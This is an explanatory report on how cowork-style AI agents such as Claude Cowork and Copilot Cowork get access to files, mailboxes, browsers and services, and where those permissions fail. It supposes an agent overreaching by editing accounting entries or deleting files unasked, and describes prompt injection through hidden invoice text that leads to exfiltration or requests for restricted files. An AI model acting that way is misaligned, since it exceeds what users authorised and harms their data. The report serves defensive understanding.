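# Cowork-Style AI Agents: How They Get Access to Files, Services and APIs, and Where Their Permissions Fail

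## What cowork-style agents are, and the terms needed to discuss them

Cowork-style agents are AI products for general office work that carry out multi-step tasks in a person's own files, accounts, browser and applications. The name comes from Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026. Microsoft followed with Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, and OpenAI and Google offer similar products called ChatGPT Work and Gemini Spark. Each is built on a large language model, the same sort of program that answers questions in a chat window. These products also let the model act, for example by opening a spreadsheet, searching a mailbox or sending a message, and the model chooses the order of these actions itself.

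Here, an *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step itself. A *tool* is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a message or deleting a file.

Suppose an office manager checks supplier invoices every month against the suppliers' order confirmation emails and the entries in an online accounting service, then tells her team which ones disagree. This month she asks an agent to do the matching and post a summary to the team's chat. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives "reconciling the quarter's spend" as a typical use, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) claims that ChatGPT Work cut the company's own month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. Even this ordinary job requires access to a folder, a mailbox, financial records and a channel that other people read.

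### Chatbots, coding agents and fixed automations

A chatbot answers a question, and the user does something with the answer. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* describes chat as a conversation the user steers turn by turn, and Cowork as a tool to which the user hands over a goal. Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork* gives sample tasks for each, such as asking chat how to use VLOOKUP, a spreadsheet formula, and having Cowork replace every VLOOKUP in a set of spreadsheets with a different formula. Only the second task changes the spreadsheets, and if the replacement goes wrong, any figures that depend on it will be wrong too.

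This boundary is getting harder to see in the interface. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* notes that both modes of ChatGPT can use connected apps, and recommends Work for tasks that have several steps or should end in a finished result. Anthropic has begun to remove the choice of mode. The important difference is which tools the model has, whatever the mode is called.

The technical difference between these products and coding agents is smaller still. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), describes the new product as built on the same foundations. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), published on launch day by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, repeats his view that Claude Code had been a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Cowork differs in who uses it and what they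 use it for. By July 2026, Anthropic reported, more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development, and business operations and content creation together made up roughly half of it. A programmer can usually read the commands a coding agent proposes, and normally keeps the project under version control, which records each change so that someone can undo it. An office manager may be able to do neither, and an email can't be taken back once it has been sent.

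Fixed automations also act, often with nobody watching, but they perform only the steps somebody wrote beforehand. For example, a mail rule might save every attachment from one supplier to one folder. With an agent, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* puts it, "You define the goal. Claude figures out how to get there." Nobody can list the agent's operations in advance, so the office manager has to give it access to everything the job might need. A *grant* is any act that gives an agent access, such as attaching a folder, signing in to a service or approving an application. All four products can also run a task on a schedule, such as every Monday morning. This doesn't make them fixed automations, because the schedule sets only the start time and the agent works out the steps each time.

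### The main products and their dates

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, only on macOS and only for subscribers to its Max plan. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it ran on the user's own computer inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got it four days later, Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, and Windows users on 10 February. It became generally available on macOS and Windows on 9 April.

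On 7 July, Anthropic began extending Cowork to the web and phones and running sessions on its own servers, so that work continues after the user closes the laptop. On 16 September, it merged Cowork with Claude chat, starting with the Pro and Max plans, a change it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat And Cowork Into One Unified Assistant* (2026) reported that Enterprise organisations would get at least 30 days' notice before any change reached them.

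By November 2026, Cowork sessions normally ran in the cloud. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a cloud session reaches local files or the user's browser through the desktop application, and the only remaining local sessions are for tasks that Pro, Max and Ultra users started on their computers before 6 October. So anything written in the spring about where Cowork's code runs describes a different arrangement from the one most users now have.

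Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March 2026, as a feature "built in close collaboration with Anthropic", in the words of Fortune (2026). It reached customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, on 30 March. The notice to administrators, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), named Anthropic as a subprocessor, meaning an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. General availability followed on 16 June. On that date, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026), the product ran on Anthropic models including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 available to Frontier customers, and it stayed off until an organisation's administrator turned it on. (The product's reference page, Microsoft's *Application card*, lists Opus 4.7 instead of 4.8. Even the makers' own pages do not always agree.)

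Copilot Cowork has run in the cloud since it became generally available, and it cannot open files on the user's device. In November 2026, Microsoft also brought chat and Cowork together on a new Copilot home screen. TuttoTech's *Copilot diventa il centro del lavoro* (2026) reported that users there can pick OpenAI or Anthropic models within their company's policy. Since the two Cowork products have drawn on the same family of models, much of the difference between them must lie in what surrounds the model: where each product runs, which services it reaches, and who must approve what.

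OpenAI, like Anthropic, first built an agent for programmers and then one for everyone else. ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, uses technology from the company's coding agent, Codex. It works across connected apps and files, and on the desktop it can also use local files, a built-in browser and the computer's own applications, clicking and typing as a person would. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a launch post that OpenAI now marks as outdated, describes a predecessor to ChatGPT Work.

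Google announced Gemini Spark at its I/O developer conference in May 2026. It can search Gmail, change calendar entries, use third-party apps and browse websites the user has signed in to. As of October 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* described it as experimental, and the company did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

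### Tools, connectors and MCP

A *read tool* only retrieves content, while a *write tool* changes something or sends something out. The agent uses a read tool when it searches the office manager's mailbox for an order confirmation, and a write tool when it posts the summary or corrects an amount in the accounting service.

An agent usually gets its tools for an outside service as a set, through a *connector*, which links it to that one service. The set can change while the connector keeps its name, so knowing that a service is "connected" tells you little about what the agent can do there. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read until 7 July 2026, when Anthropic added tools to draft and send email, manage calendar events and create or update files, according to its release notes. Teams, Microsoft's chat program, stayed read-only. An office manager whose colleagues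 talk in Teams could therefore have had Claude read their messages through this connector that July, but not post the invoice summary through it. Copilot Cowork can post in Teams once the user approves.

Most of this traffic follows the *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, the common standard by which connectors offer tools to an agent. A program called an MCP server connects the agent to the service. It gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, then receives the agent's calls and returns the results. Anthropic's connectors use MCP, according to the third-party guide Claude for Operators. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that since 29 June 2026 Spark users have been able to add an app of their own by entering the address of its MCP server, which lets them connect services that the agent's maker had no part in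 building.

The makers use different terms. Microsoft uses "connector" only for services outside Microsoft 365, so Outlook is not a connector in Copilot Cowork, but in Claude all of Microsoft 365 is a connector. Google uses the term "Connected Apps". OpenAI connects services through what it calls "plugins". Anthropic and Microsoft use "plugin" for a package that can contain both connectors and skills, which are written instructions for a particular kind of work.

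### One task, step by step

Anthropic and Microsoft both publish short accounts of how a task runs. In outline, both say that the agent receives a request, plans, carries out the steps and returns a result. For the invoices, the underlying cycle is as follows.

1. **Request.** The product's software assembles one long text from the maker's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the office manager's message. It passes this text to the model.
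2. **Plan.** The model writes out the steps: list the folder, open each invoice, find the matching email, look up the accounting entry, compare the amounts, write the summary.
3. **Tool call.** The model cannot touch a file. It can only produce text, so it produces a short structured passage with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, here the tool that lists a folder. The surrounding software recognises the passage as a call and carries it out.
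4. **Result read back.** The software adds the outcome, say 38 file names, to the end of the text and passes the whole of it to the model again.
5. **Next call.** With the request, the plan and the file names all in front of it, the model produces another call, which opens the first invoice.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer that contains no call. If the agent reads one invoice, runs one email search and looks up one accounting entry for each supplier, it performs 114 reads before its first write.

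The model usually has to change its plan along the way. Suppose one invoice is for £1,840 but the accounting entry is for £1,480, and the plan doesn't cover that case. The model might search the mailbox for a credit note, or open last month's invoice from the same supplier to see whether somebody swapped two digits. Its whole advantage over a mail rule is that it decides what to do next based on what it reads.

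Code that the agent writes, for instance to add up totals, runs in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer or network. Before the agent posts the summary to the team's chat, the product may pause for a *confirmation*, in which the user must allow or refuse the action.

### Prompt injection

In step 4 the model receives text, as it did in step 1. The office manager's request, the maker's instructions and the wording of a supplier's invoice all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The software labels which passages came from the user and which from a tool, and makers train their models to treat the two differently, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. No separate channel carries only commands, so how much a passage affects the next step depends on what the model has learned. An ordinary accounting program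 keeps commands separate from data, so it stores the text in an invoice's memo field without ever acting on it.

*Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, to make it act against its user. One of the 38 invoices might contain a line, in white type on a white page, addressed to any AI system that opens the file. The office manager would never see it, but the model would receive it along with the amounts and dates. Anthropic's launch post mentioned content that Claude might encounter on the internet, while Google also includes emails, documents and multimedia. Only Google's broader description covers the invoice. The Decoder's January 2026 report on the launch, *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities to people*, described the weakness as a fundamental flaw of large language models, known since GPT-3 (a model from 2020)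 and still unsolved.

The model can't simply disregard every instruction it finds in a file, because some of them affect its task. Invoices, for example, are full of instructions. The agent can safely ignore "Pay within 30 days", but it would get the matching wrong if it ignored "This invoice replaces number 2207", which is close to an instruction. The agent is only better than the mail rule if the content it reads can change what it does, and attackers rely on content having that effect.

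The aim of such attacks is often *exfiltration*, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. One of Google's examples is an agent that takes private information from a user's emails and posts it on a public website.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude might misinterpret an instruction and do something destructive, such as deleting local files. *Overreach* is when an agent, with no attacker involved, uses its access to do something the user did not authorise. If the agent finds £1,480 in the accounts and £1,840 on the invoice, and changes the accounts to match the invoice, it has overreached, because the office manager asked only for a comparison and a summary.

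## How an agent is given files, accounts, browsers and desktops

Before the agent can match invoices, the office manager has to give it access to the folder, the mailbox, the accounts and the team's chat. She can attach a folder, sign in to a service through a connector, let the agent use a browser, let it operate applications on her screen, or supply a key or a small program for another system. Each method gives the agent a different amount of access, and the access ends in a different way.

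According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser if no connector exists for the job, and controls the screen directly only when neither will work. Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons. This order also runs roughly from the narrowest access to the broadest, so an agent that finds no connector may move to a channel with fewer limits.

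### An attached folder

A user attaches a folder by choosing it in the desktop app. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* gives the most detailed account of what happens next. It covers an edition of the app that companies run on a third party's platform, but notes where the standard app behaves the same way. In both editions, users can attach any folder that their account on the computer can open. The agent can then read, create and change files anywhere in that folder and its subfolders, so a user who attaches invoices for Claude to read also lets it overwrite them.

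Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes one exception: Cowork needs the user's permission before it permanently deletes a file. This rule doesn't cover saving a wrong figure over a right one, which can lose just as much. The page also advises users to avoid giving Cowork access to financial documents. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice job, although Anthropic advertises a similar use. The advice to keep backups and set up a dedicated working folder is easier to follow. The office manager could copy the month's 38 invoices into a new folder and attach only that folder.

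The desktop app enforces the boundary. In the third-party edition, an administrator can restrict which folders users may attach, and the app checks where a path actually leads, because a link in a permitted folder could point to a forbidden one. On Windows, only the user can attach a network drive, through the folder picker. On a Mac, the third-party edition treats network drives as local folders, so this rule presumably doesn't apply.

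Copilot Cowork can't open local files, so the user uploads a file or works with one in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage. As of June 2026, Microsoft limited Copilot Cowork there to what the user's account could already open. This can be far more than one folder, since a SharePoint site may hold a whole department's files. Copilot Cowork couldn't delete files or folders in either service, and it couldn't read encrypted or rights-protected files.

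To end Claude's access to her folders quickly, the office manager can close the desktop app. This works because of where Cowork now runs.

### Local and cloud sessions after 6 October 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes Cowork's original, local sessions. The agent loop, the software that passes text to the model and carries out its calls, runs directly on the user's computer, as do file reads and writes in attached folders. Only the code that Claude writes runs inside a virtual machine, which is also on the user's computer. The model runs on remote servers, so the text of an invoice is sent to them when Claude reads it, but the working files stay on the computer.

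On 6 October 2026, Anthropic moved all new tasks on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) to the cloud. Its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that the company removed the "Only on your computer" setting and switched over anyone still using it the next time they opened the app. These users can't switch back. Team and Enterprise organisations can still run local sessions on existing desktop installations.

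In a cloud session, the loop and the code run on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic creates for that session and destroys afterwards. If the agent needs the twelfth invoice, the session sends a request, through a connection that Anthropic manages, to the desktop app on the office manager's laptop. The app checks that the file is in an attached folder and that her permissions allow the call. Claude then fetches a copy of that one file and works on it in the cloud. Requests to save something in the folder go through the same app and the same check.

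If she closes the laptop after the twelfth invoice, the session keeps running but can't open the thirteenth. It can still search her mailbox, because Anthropic's servers call connectors directly. A session she starts on her phone can't reach the folder, even if the desktop app is open. Anthropic allows access to local files only in sessions started on the desktop and in scheduled tasks.

Users' folders stay on their computers, as Anthropic tells them, but Anthropic's servers process every local file that Claude opens. Closing the app stops Claude from reading more files but does not delete the copies it has already made. When a user deletes a session, Anthropic also deletes the copies Claude fetched. As a general rule, Anthropic removes deleted tasks from its backend storage within 30 days, according to its introductory help page.

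The move improves security because Claude's code no longer runs on the user's machine and the sandbox can't reach addresses inside a home or office network. It doesn't reduce what Claude can read or do through the access it already has. Anthropic now recommends Claude Code for new tasks that must run on the user's own computer, but that tool is made for programmers and is a poor fit for an office manager.

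### A connector and its OAuth sign-in

The mailbox and the accounting service are on other companies' servers, so the office manager uses connectors for them. She picks each one from Anthropic's directory. If a service isn't listed, she can add a custom connector by entering a name and the address of an MCP server.

The service then needs some proof that Claude is acting for her. Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one company's program access to her account at another company without revealing her password. Sharing the password would give Claude access to everything it opens, and she could end that access only by changing the password. An *OAuth scope* is a named range of operations that a service allows the holder of an access token to perform. One scope might cover reading mail, and another sending it.

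*OAuth for Remote MCP Servers*, an unofficial technical guide, traces the messages that pass between Claude and a company's MCP server during a sign-in. With the usual OAuth details filled in, the sequence is this:

1. Claude's servers ask the MCP server where its users sign in, and register there. The server issues a client ID, which identifies Claude and isn't secret.
2. The office manager's browser opens the service's own sign-in page. She enters her password there, so Anthropic never receives it. A consent screen then shows her which application wants access and, normally, which scopes it is asking for.
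3. When she agrees, the service sends her browser back to an address at claude.ai with a short-lived code attached. The code shows that she consented, but nobody can read her mail with it.
4. Anthropic's servers send the code to the service together with a random string, the verifier. Before the sign-in page opened, they had already sent a hash of that string, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the original. The service hashes the verifier and compares the two. A thief who had intercepted only the code would fail this test.
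5. If the hashes match, the service returns an access token. Anyone who presents the token gets in, within its scopes and until it expires. Anthropic stores it and can renew it without asking her to sign in again.
6. Later, the model writes a call to search the mailbox for an order confirmation. Anthropic's servers attach the token and send the request to the MCP server. The service checks the token and runs the search, and the results go back into the text that the model reads.

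According to Anthropic, connector tokens never enter the sandbox, so code running there can't steal them. However, the agent can still use a token without holding it, because Anthropic's servers attach the token to the model's call. Unless another check stops the call first, they do this whether the model is following the office manager's request or instructions in white text in an invoice.

Both the service and Claude's settings limit what Claude can do. At the service, the token's scopes and the user's own rights limit each call. Anthropic notes that Claude can't reach a file or channel that the user can't open there. In Claude's settings, the user can allow, block or require approval for a single tool or a group of tools. Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector in July 2026. According to its release notes, before Claude could use them, an administrator of Entra, Microsoft's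 sign-in system, had to consent to a larger set of permissions, and an administrator then had to enable the tools in Claude.

Some connectors ask the user to sign in only when a request requires it. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* describes a server that lets anyone browse a product catalogue but asks for a sign-in when the agent requests an order history. The consent screen can therefore appear mid-task, when the user may be more inclined to dismiss it.

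Other custom connectors use one credential that several people share. Claude can then access whatever that credential allows, regardless of who is asking, and the server may be unable to identify that person. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* explains that Claude does not pass on user IDs or IP addresses, so OAuth is the only way to identify individual users.

If the office manager switches a connector off in one conversation, Claude stays signed in to the service, and she can switch the connector back on in any conversation. "Disconnect" signs Claude out, and "Remove" takes the connector off her account. Many services also list the applications a user has authorised, and she can revoke the token there.

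OpenAI's *Authentication*, a guide for developers, requires the same verifier check for services that connect to ChatGPT. It also requires the sign-in to name the server that the token is for, so that another server can refuse the token. For Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for organisations, the unofficial guide adds a registration step for an administrator. According to Microsoft's reference page, Copilot Cowork is limited to the user's existing permissions, but the page doesn't describe the sign-in.

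### A browser with the user's logins

Claude can use a browser built into the desktop app to open and read pages, click, type and fill in forms. This lets it work with sites that have no connector, including many supplier portals. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, Anthropic's August 2026 launch post, gives the example of collecting the month's invoices from such a portal.

The built-in browser starts without any of the user's logins. The user can sign in to a site there or import cookies from their usual browser. A login cookie is a small piece of data that a website uses to recognise a browser that has already signed in, so importing it lets the built-in browser continue the signed-in session without the password.

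The default for this import seems to have changed within three months. In August, Anthropic left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them. By November, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* described a list in which every site starts selected, with banking, email and sign-in provider sites labelled at the top. A user who accepts the list without reading it now imports those logins, which the August default would have excluded. Sign-in provider logins may matter most, since one can open many other services. Whatever the user signs in to also remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

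The alternative is Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* states that the extension uses her existing logins, so she approves sites instead of handing over a login. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it would use and needs further approval to go beyond them. For some sites, the user can allow a single action or every future action. Even where she has allowed every future action, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

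The guide also lists actions that Claude must never take in Chrome, such as making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting messages and completing instructions from emails or web content. The guide doesn't explain how Anthropic enforces this last ban. Software can compare a web address with a list of approved sites, but deciding whether a sentence on a page counts as an instruction takes judgement.

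The built-in browser also asks before Claude acts on a site for the first time. In both browsers, Anthropic blocks sites it considers high-risk and runs automated checks on what Claude does. These limits have to be set on the agent's side because the website usually can't set them. An OAuth token identifies the program making the call and carries its scopes, but a browser session shows only that the office manager has signed in, so the site gives Claude the same access it gives her. A connector's limits don't apply in the browser either. For example, Claude's Teams connector was read-only in July 2026, but a signed-in user can post in Teams through a browser.

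In Chrome, she can revoke access to a site in the extension's settings. Anthropic's help page for the built-in browser has no instructions for clearing a saved login, although signing out on the site should normally end the session.

Gemini Spark handles logins much like Claude in Chrome. By contrast, MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* reports that ChatGPT keeps the login process separate from the model's activity and checks the login page for signs of phishing.

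### Screenshots, clicks and typing

If the accounts are in an old desktop program with neither a connector nor a website, Claude can operate that program on the screen, which Anthropic calls computer use. As of November 2026, it was in beta on the individual plans, and Anthropic was gradually extending it to Team and Enterprise plans. The user turns it on in the desktop app's settings, and Claude asks before it uses each application. Once she agrees, Claude takes screenshots to locate things on the screen, then clicks and types as she would.

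This access is hard to confine because there is no sandbox between Claude and the application. Through an approved program, Claude can open, change or delete files outside the attached folders, and Cowork's deletion prompt doesn't cover deletions made this way. The screenshots may also capture a salary spreadsheet that is open next to the accounts.

An agent approved to use one application can trigger actions in another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an approved email program and the link opens in Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

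Apart from the prompts, the main barrier is a blocklist. Anthropic blocks some sensitive applications by default, including trading platforms and cryptocurrency apps, and the user can add others. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds or deleting files, but warns that it may still do both. Anthropic's help page gives no time limit for an approval, but the user can withdraw access by blocking an application or turning computer use off.

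OpenWork, another desktop agent, allows narrower access. The user selects one window and approves one of three levels: reading the window, using the controls it exposes to accessibility software, or taking over the mouse and keyboard. Each approval lasts for one session, up to 15 minutes. For the invoice job, reading would be enough while the right entry is on the screen, but the agent would need more access to move to the next entry.

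Microsoft's June 2026 feature list for Copilot Cowork includes neither browser control nor screen control, so Copilot Cowork users had fewer of these permissions to manage than users of Claude Cowork or ChatGPT Work.

### API keys and local MCP servers

Some services accept an *API key*, a long string that a program presents in place of a user's sign-in. Someone creates the key in the service's settings and pastes it into the configuration of the program that connects the agent to the service, and no consent screen appears. The service enforces any limits attached to the key. The key normally works for anyone who holds it until it expires or someone cancels it at the service. Removing the connector from the agent doesn't cancel the key.

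Claude's ordinary connectors, by contrast, tend to rely on authorization from individual users. Anthropic doesn't support the form of OAuth in which one machine signs in to another without a user. Even where Anthropic holds a service's client credentials, it still sends each user through a consent screen.

Keys have a larger role in Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, which acts under its own accounts. Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* lists a connection to the monitoring service Datadog that uses API keys, and one to Google's data warehouse BigQuery that uses a service-account key for read-only queries. A key can give an agent less access than a person's login would. If the accounting service could issue a key that only allows the agent to look up entries, it would suit the invoice job better than the office manager's own login.

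A *local MCP server* is a program on the user's computer that offers tools to the agent, for example to query a database on the office network. Users install one as a desktop extension or as part of a plugin. A cloud session can call its tools only through the desktop app, which must be open. Anthropic warns that a local MCP server has the same permissions as any other program the user runs. The desktop app can refuse a call to one of the server's tools, but the server can still open files outside the attached folders, and what it does with them depends on whoever wrote it. Closing the desktop app cuts cloud sessions off from the server, but the user must uninstall the extension or plugin to remove it.

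### What the invoice task needs and what the grants allow

Suppose the office manager's company uses Microsoft 365 for email, Slack for team chat and an online accounting service. The table compares what the job needs with what each grant would allow. She would need some of the grants only if an invoice or the accounts were somewhere else. The entries for the accounting service and the supplier's portal are typical cases, since the details depend on the service.

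| Grant | What the task needs from it | What the grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Attached folder of invoices | Read 38 files | Read, change and create any file in the folder and its subfolders; delete files after a prompt |
| Microsoft 365 connector with write tools enabled | Find and read 38 order confirmations | Search and read her email; send and organise it; change mailbox settings and calendar events; create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint |
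| Accounting connector | Look up 38 entries | Any operation that the connector offers and that both the token's scopes and her own account permit, possibly including changes to entries |
| Slack connector | Post one summary in one channel | Search Slack and send messages, in any channel she can use |
| Built-in browser, signed in to a supplier's portal (if the invoice is only there) | Download one invoice | Most of what the portal lets her do, within Cowork's own approvals and blocks; the login stays available for later sessions |
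| Computer use (if the accounts are in a desktop program) | Read 38 entries on the screen | See, click and type throughout the program, and use it to open or change files outside the attached folder |
| API key for the accounting service (if it offers no OAuth sign-in) | Look up 38 entries | Every operation the key permits, until it expires or somebody cancels it |
| Local MCP server (if the accounts are in a database on the office network) | Look up 38 entries | Every tool the server offers; the program itself runs with her own rights on the computer |

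## Acting as the user: inherited authority and least privilege

When a request reaches the mailbox or the accounting service, the service looks up the rights of the *principal*, the computer security term for whoever is making the request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. An agent can make requests under the user's name, with all or only some of her rights, or under a name of its own.

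### Three arrangements

Copilot Cowork works inside Microsoft 365 as the user, with nearly all the user's rights. Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations*, a training page from the preview period, says "Cowork acts as you". Cowork uses the office manager's sign-in to Entra, so it can normally open any SharePoint file she can read. An agent that uses a browser with her logins gets her access to those sites in the same way. Microsoft's June 2026 feature list left out Cowork's browser, but Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* says Cowork can complete web tasks in Edge on her device, on sites where she has already signed in.

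Under the second arrangement, the agent still acts for the user, but through an OAuth token whose scopes can allow less than she can do herself, but never more. Claude's connectors mostly work this way. So do Copilot's live connectors to outside services, which Microsoft says need OAuth so that Copilot can query the source "on behalf of the signed-in user".

The third possibility is to give the agent its own account, with rights that somebody chose for it. Claude Tag, the Slack agent, has such accounts. Microsoft also supports separate identities for agents, and RCPmag's *Microsoft announces general availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported a preview feature that sends data about them to Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring product. An agent with its own account starts with no access to anybody's mailbox, so someone has to decide what it needs. The four cowork-style products skip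 that decision for a person's own mail and files by using that person's access.

One session often mixes these arrangements. If the office manager ran the invoice job in Copilot Cowork, the agent would search her mail as her and look up the accounts through a token. ChatGPT Work and Gemini Spark mix them too, since both can use connected apps as well as websites where the user has signed in.

### Least privilege

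Least privilege is the sixth of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information. They write that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *CSE 127*), mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine if a privilege is misused.

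The main reason for least privilege doesn't depend on there being an attacker or on anyone predicting what will go wrong, so it applies to overreach as much as to prompt injection. If the agent can only look things up in the accounts, it can't change £1,480 to £1,840, whether the model misread the office manager's request or followed a hidden line in an invoice.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because it is harder to list in advance what the agent's job requires. A payroll program does the same job every month, so its programmers can list the files it needs. An agent's job comes as a sentence from the user. The invoice job looks just as predictable, with 38 files, 38 emails, 38 accounting entries and one message to post, until the agent finds the invoice that doesn't match. To explain the difference, it might need a credit note, last month's invoices or a chat in which somebody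 agreed a discount. If the office manager grants access only to what she listed beforehand, the agent will report the mismatch and stop, which may be all she wanted. If she also wants an explanation, she has to grant access to places the agent won't need in most months.

The connector also stays in place for the next task. Next week she may ask the agent to follow up on a late delivery, which requires sending email. Unless she changes the settings between tasks, the agent must have enough access for every job she might give it, and even the minimum access that covers them all is broad.

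Scopes don't help much here, because each service defines them by its own operations. Gmail's gmail.readonly scope, for example, lets an outside program read every message in the mailbox. The gmail.send scope allows sending but not reading, and gmail.metadata covers headers such as the sender and subject but not the message body. No scope is limited to this month's order confirmations from particular suppliers. If the mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the task needs 38, the narrowest scope that includes message text covers about 500 times as many messages as the task needs.

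Narrower scopes are possible. In Google Drive, the drive.readonly scope covers all of a user's files, but drive.file covers only files that the program created or that the user opened with it or shared with it. This kind of access would suit the invoices, which the office manager can point to, but not the order confirmations, which she wants the agent to find for her.

Narrow grants also interrupt the work. An agent that needed permission for each of its 114 reads would save the office manager very little time, and a single broad grant removes those pauses. Microsoft presents wide access as part of what makes Copilot Cowork useful. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, Cowork looks beyond the files the user points to, across her email, meetings, files, chats and calendar. Limiting it to the files she chose would remove this feature.

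The same pressure works against two more of the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default and list the exceptions, because a mistake in such a list tends to shut out someone who will soon complain, while a mistake in a list of things to block lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Claude's cookie import in November 2026 works like a block list, because every site is selected until the user unticks it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every access, and were sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does.

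Still, least privilege is easier to apply to writes than to reads. What an agent needs to read depends on what it finds as it works, but the user usually states what it should change or send. The office manager asked for one message in one channel, so she can switch off the write tools for email and accounts, or require approval for them, without affecting the matching.

### Copilot Cowork and the access people already have

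Suppose the office manager's company keeps its invoices in SharePoint and its mail in Outlook. She signs in and asks Copilot Cowork to do the matching. Its search layer, which Microsoft calls Work IQ, also uses signals such as whom she works with. Her account's permissions determine what the search can return.

The user's permissions limit what Copilot Cowork can access, and its actual access is slightly narrower. In June 2026, for example, it was barred from encrypted files even if the user could read them.

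This model spares administrators from writing a second set of access rules for the agent and keeping it consistent with the first, because the company has already decided who may open what. If the office manager moves to another department and loses access to the finance site, Copilot Cowork can't open the site for her either. According to Smartsheet (2026), the same rule applies when Copilot works in its online project management service, where every action runs under the user's own permissions.

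The rule also holds when the model makes a request it shouldn't. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* explains that the outside service enforces the permissions on its own data. Hidden text in an invoice might lead the model to request the directors' salary file, but the service will refuse if the office manager has no access to that file. Microsoft says this limit prevents privilege escalation, in which a program or person gains rights they shouldn't have. That is a fair claim, but the limit doesn't control how the agent uses the access the office manager does have.

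Copilot Cowork also carries over sensitivity labels, the tags such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to files and emails. It shows the label of each file or email it refers to, along with the highest label in the conversation. The June release also included label inheritance, which is meant to give new content the label of its sources.

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive content and stop people or programs from using it in ways the company forbids. The preview-era training page stated that DLP policies applied to all Cowork interactions, but when the product became generally available on 16 June, RCPmag reported that DLP support would come later. *Copilot Cowork Governance* (Heil, 2026), an independent consultant's account, reports that by November DLP covered typed prompts, labelled files in storage, web searches and emails sent since the start of 2025. It couldn't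 scan the contents of files that users uploaded directly into a prompt. An administrator who relied on the training page would have expected more protection than Cowork had.

The main objection to the model is *oversharing*, which means that more people can open a file or site than need to. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork*, a May 2026 guide from the security company PromptArmor, lists the usual sources: Teams memberships that nobody ended, SharePoint sites open to the whole organisation, and OneDrive links that work for anyone who has them. Copilot Cowork inherits all the access these give the user.

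Suppose the office manager joined a Teams group in 2023 to help plan an office move. Somebody later stored a draft list of redundancies there, and nobody removed her from the group. For three years this did no harm, because she never looked. Now she asks Copilot Cowork for background on next year's staffing budget, and the draft is among the results. She always had permission to open the file, so no rule has failed, but the company had been relying on her not knowing it was there.

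An attacker who gets hidden instructions into something the agent reads could use the same forgotten access. PromptArmor also points out that Copilot Cowork can reorganise folders, which might move sensitive files to places that more people can open. Files already shared by mistake could then be exposed to more people.

PromptArmor sells security services, and its guide describes what could happen without measuring how often it does. But the mechanism follows from Microsoft's own description of the product, so the objection doesn't depend on PromptArmor's word. *Copilot Cowork reaches GA with SharePoint permission stakes*, from Collab365, a community site for Microsoft 365 users, argues that before June small teams of administrators could put off dealing with old links and neglected sites, but that general availability means they no longer can.

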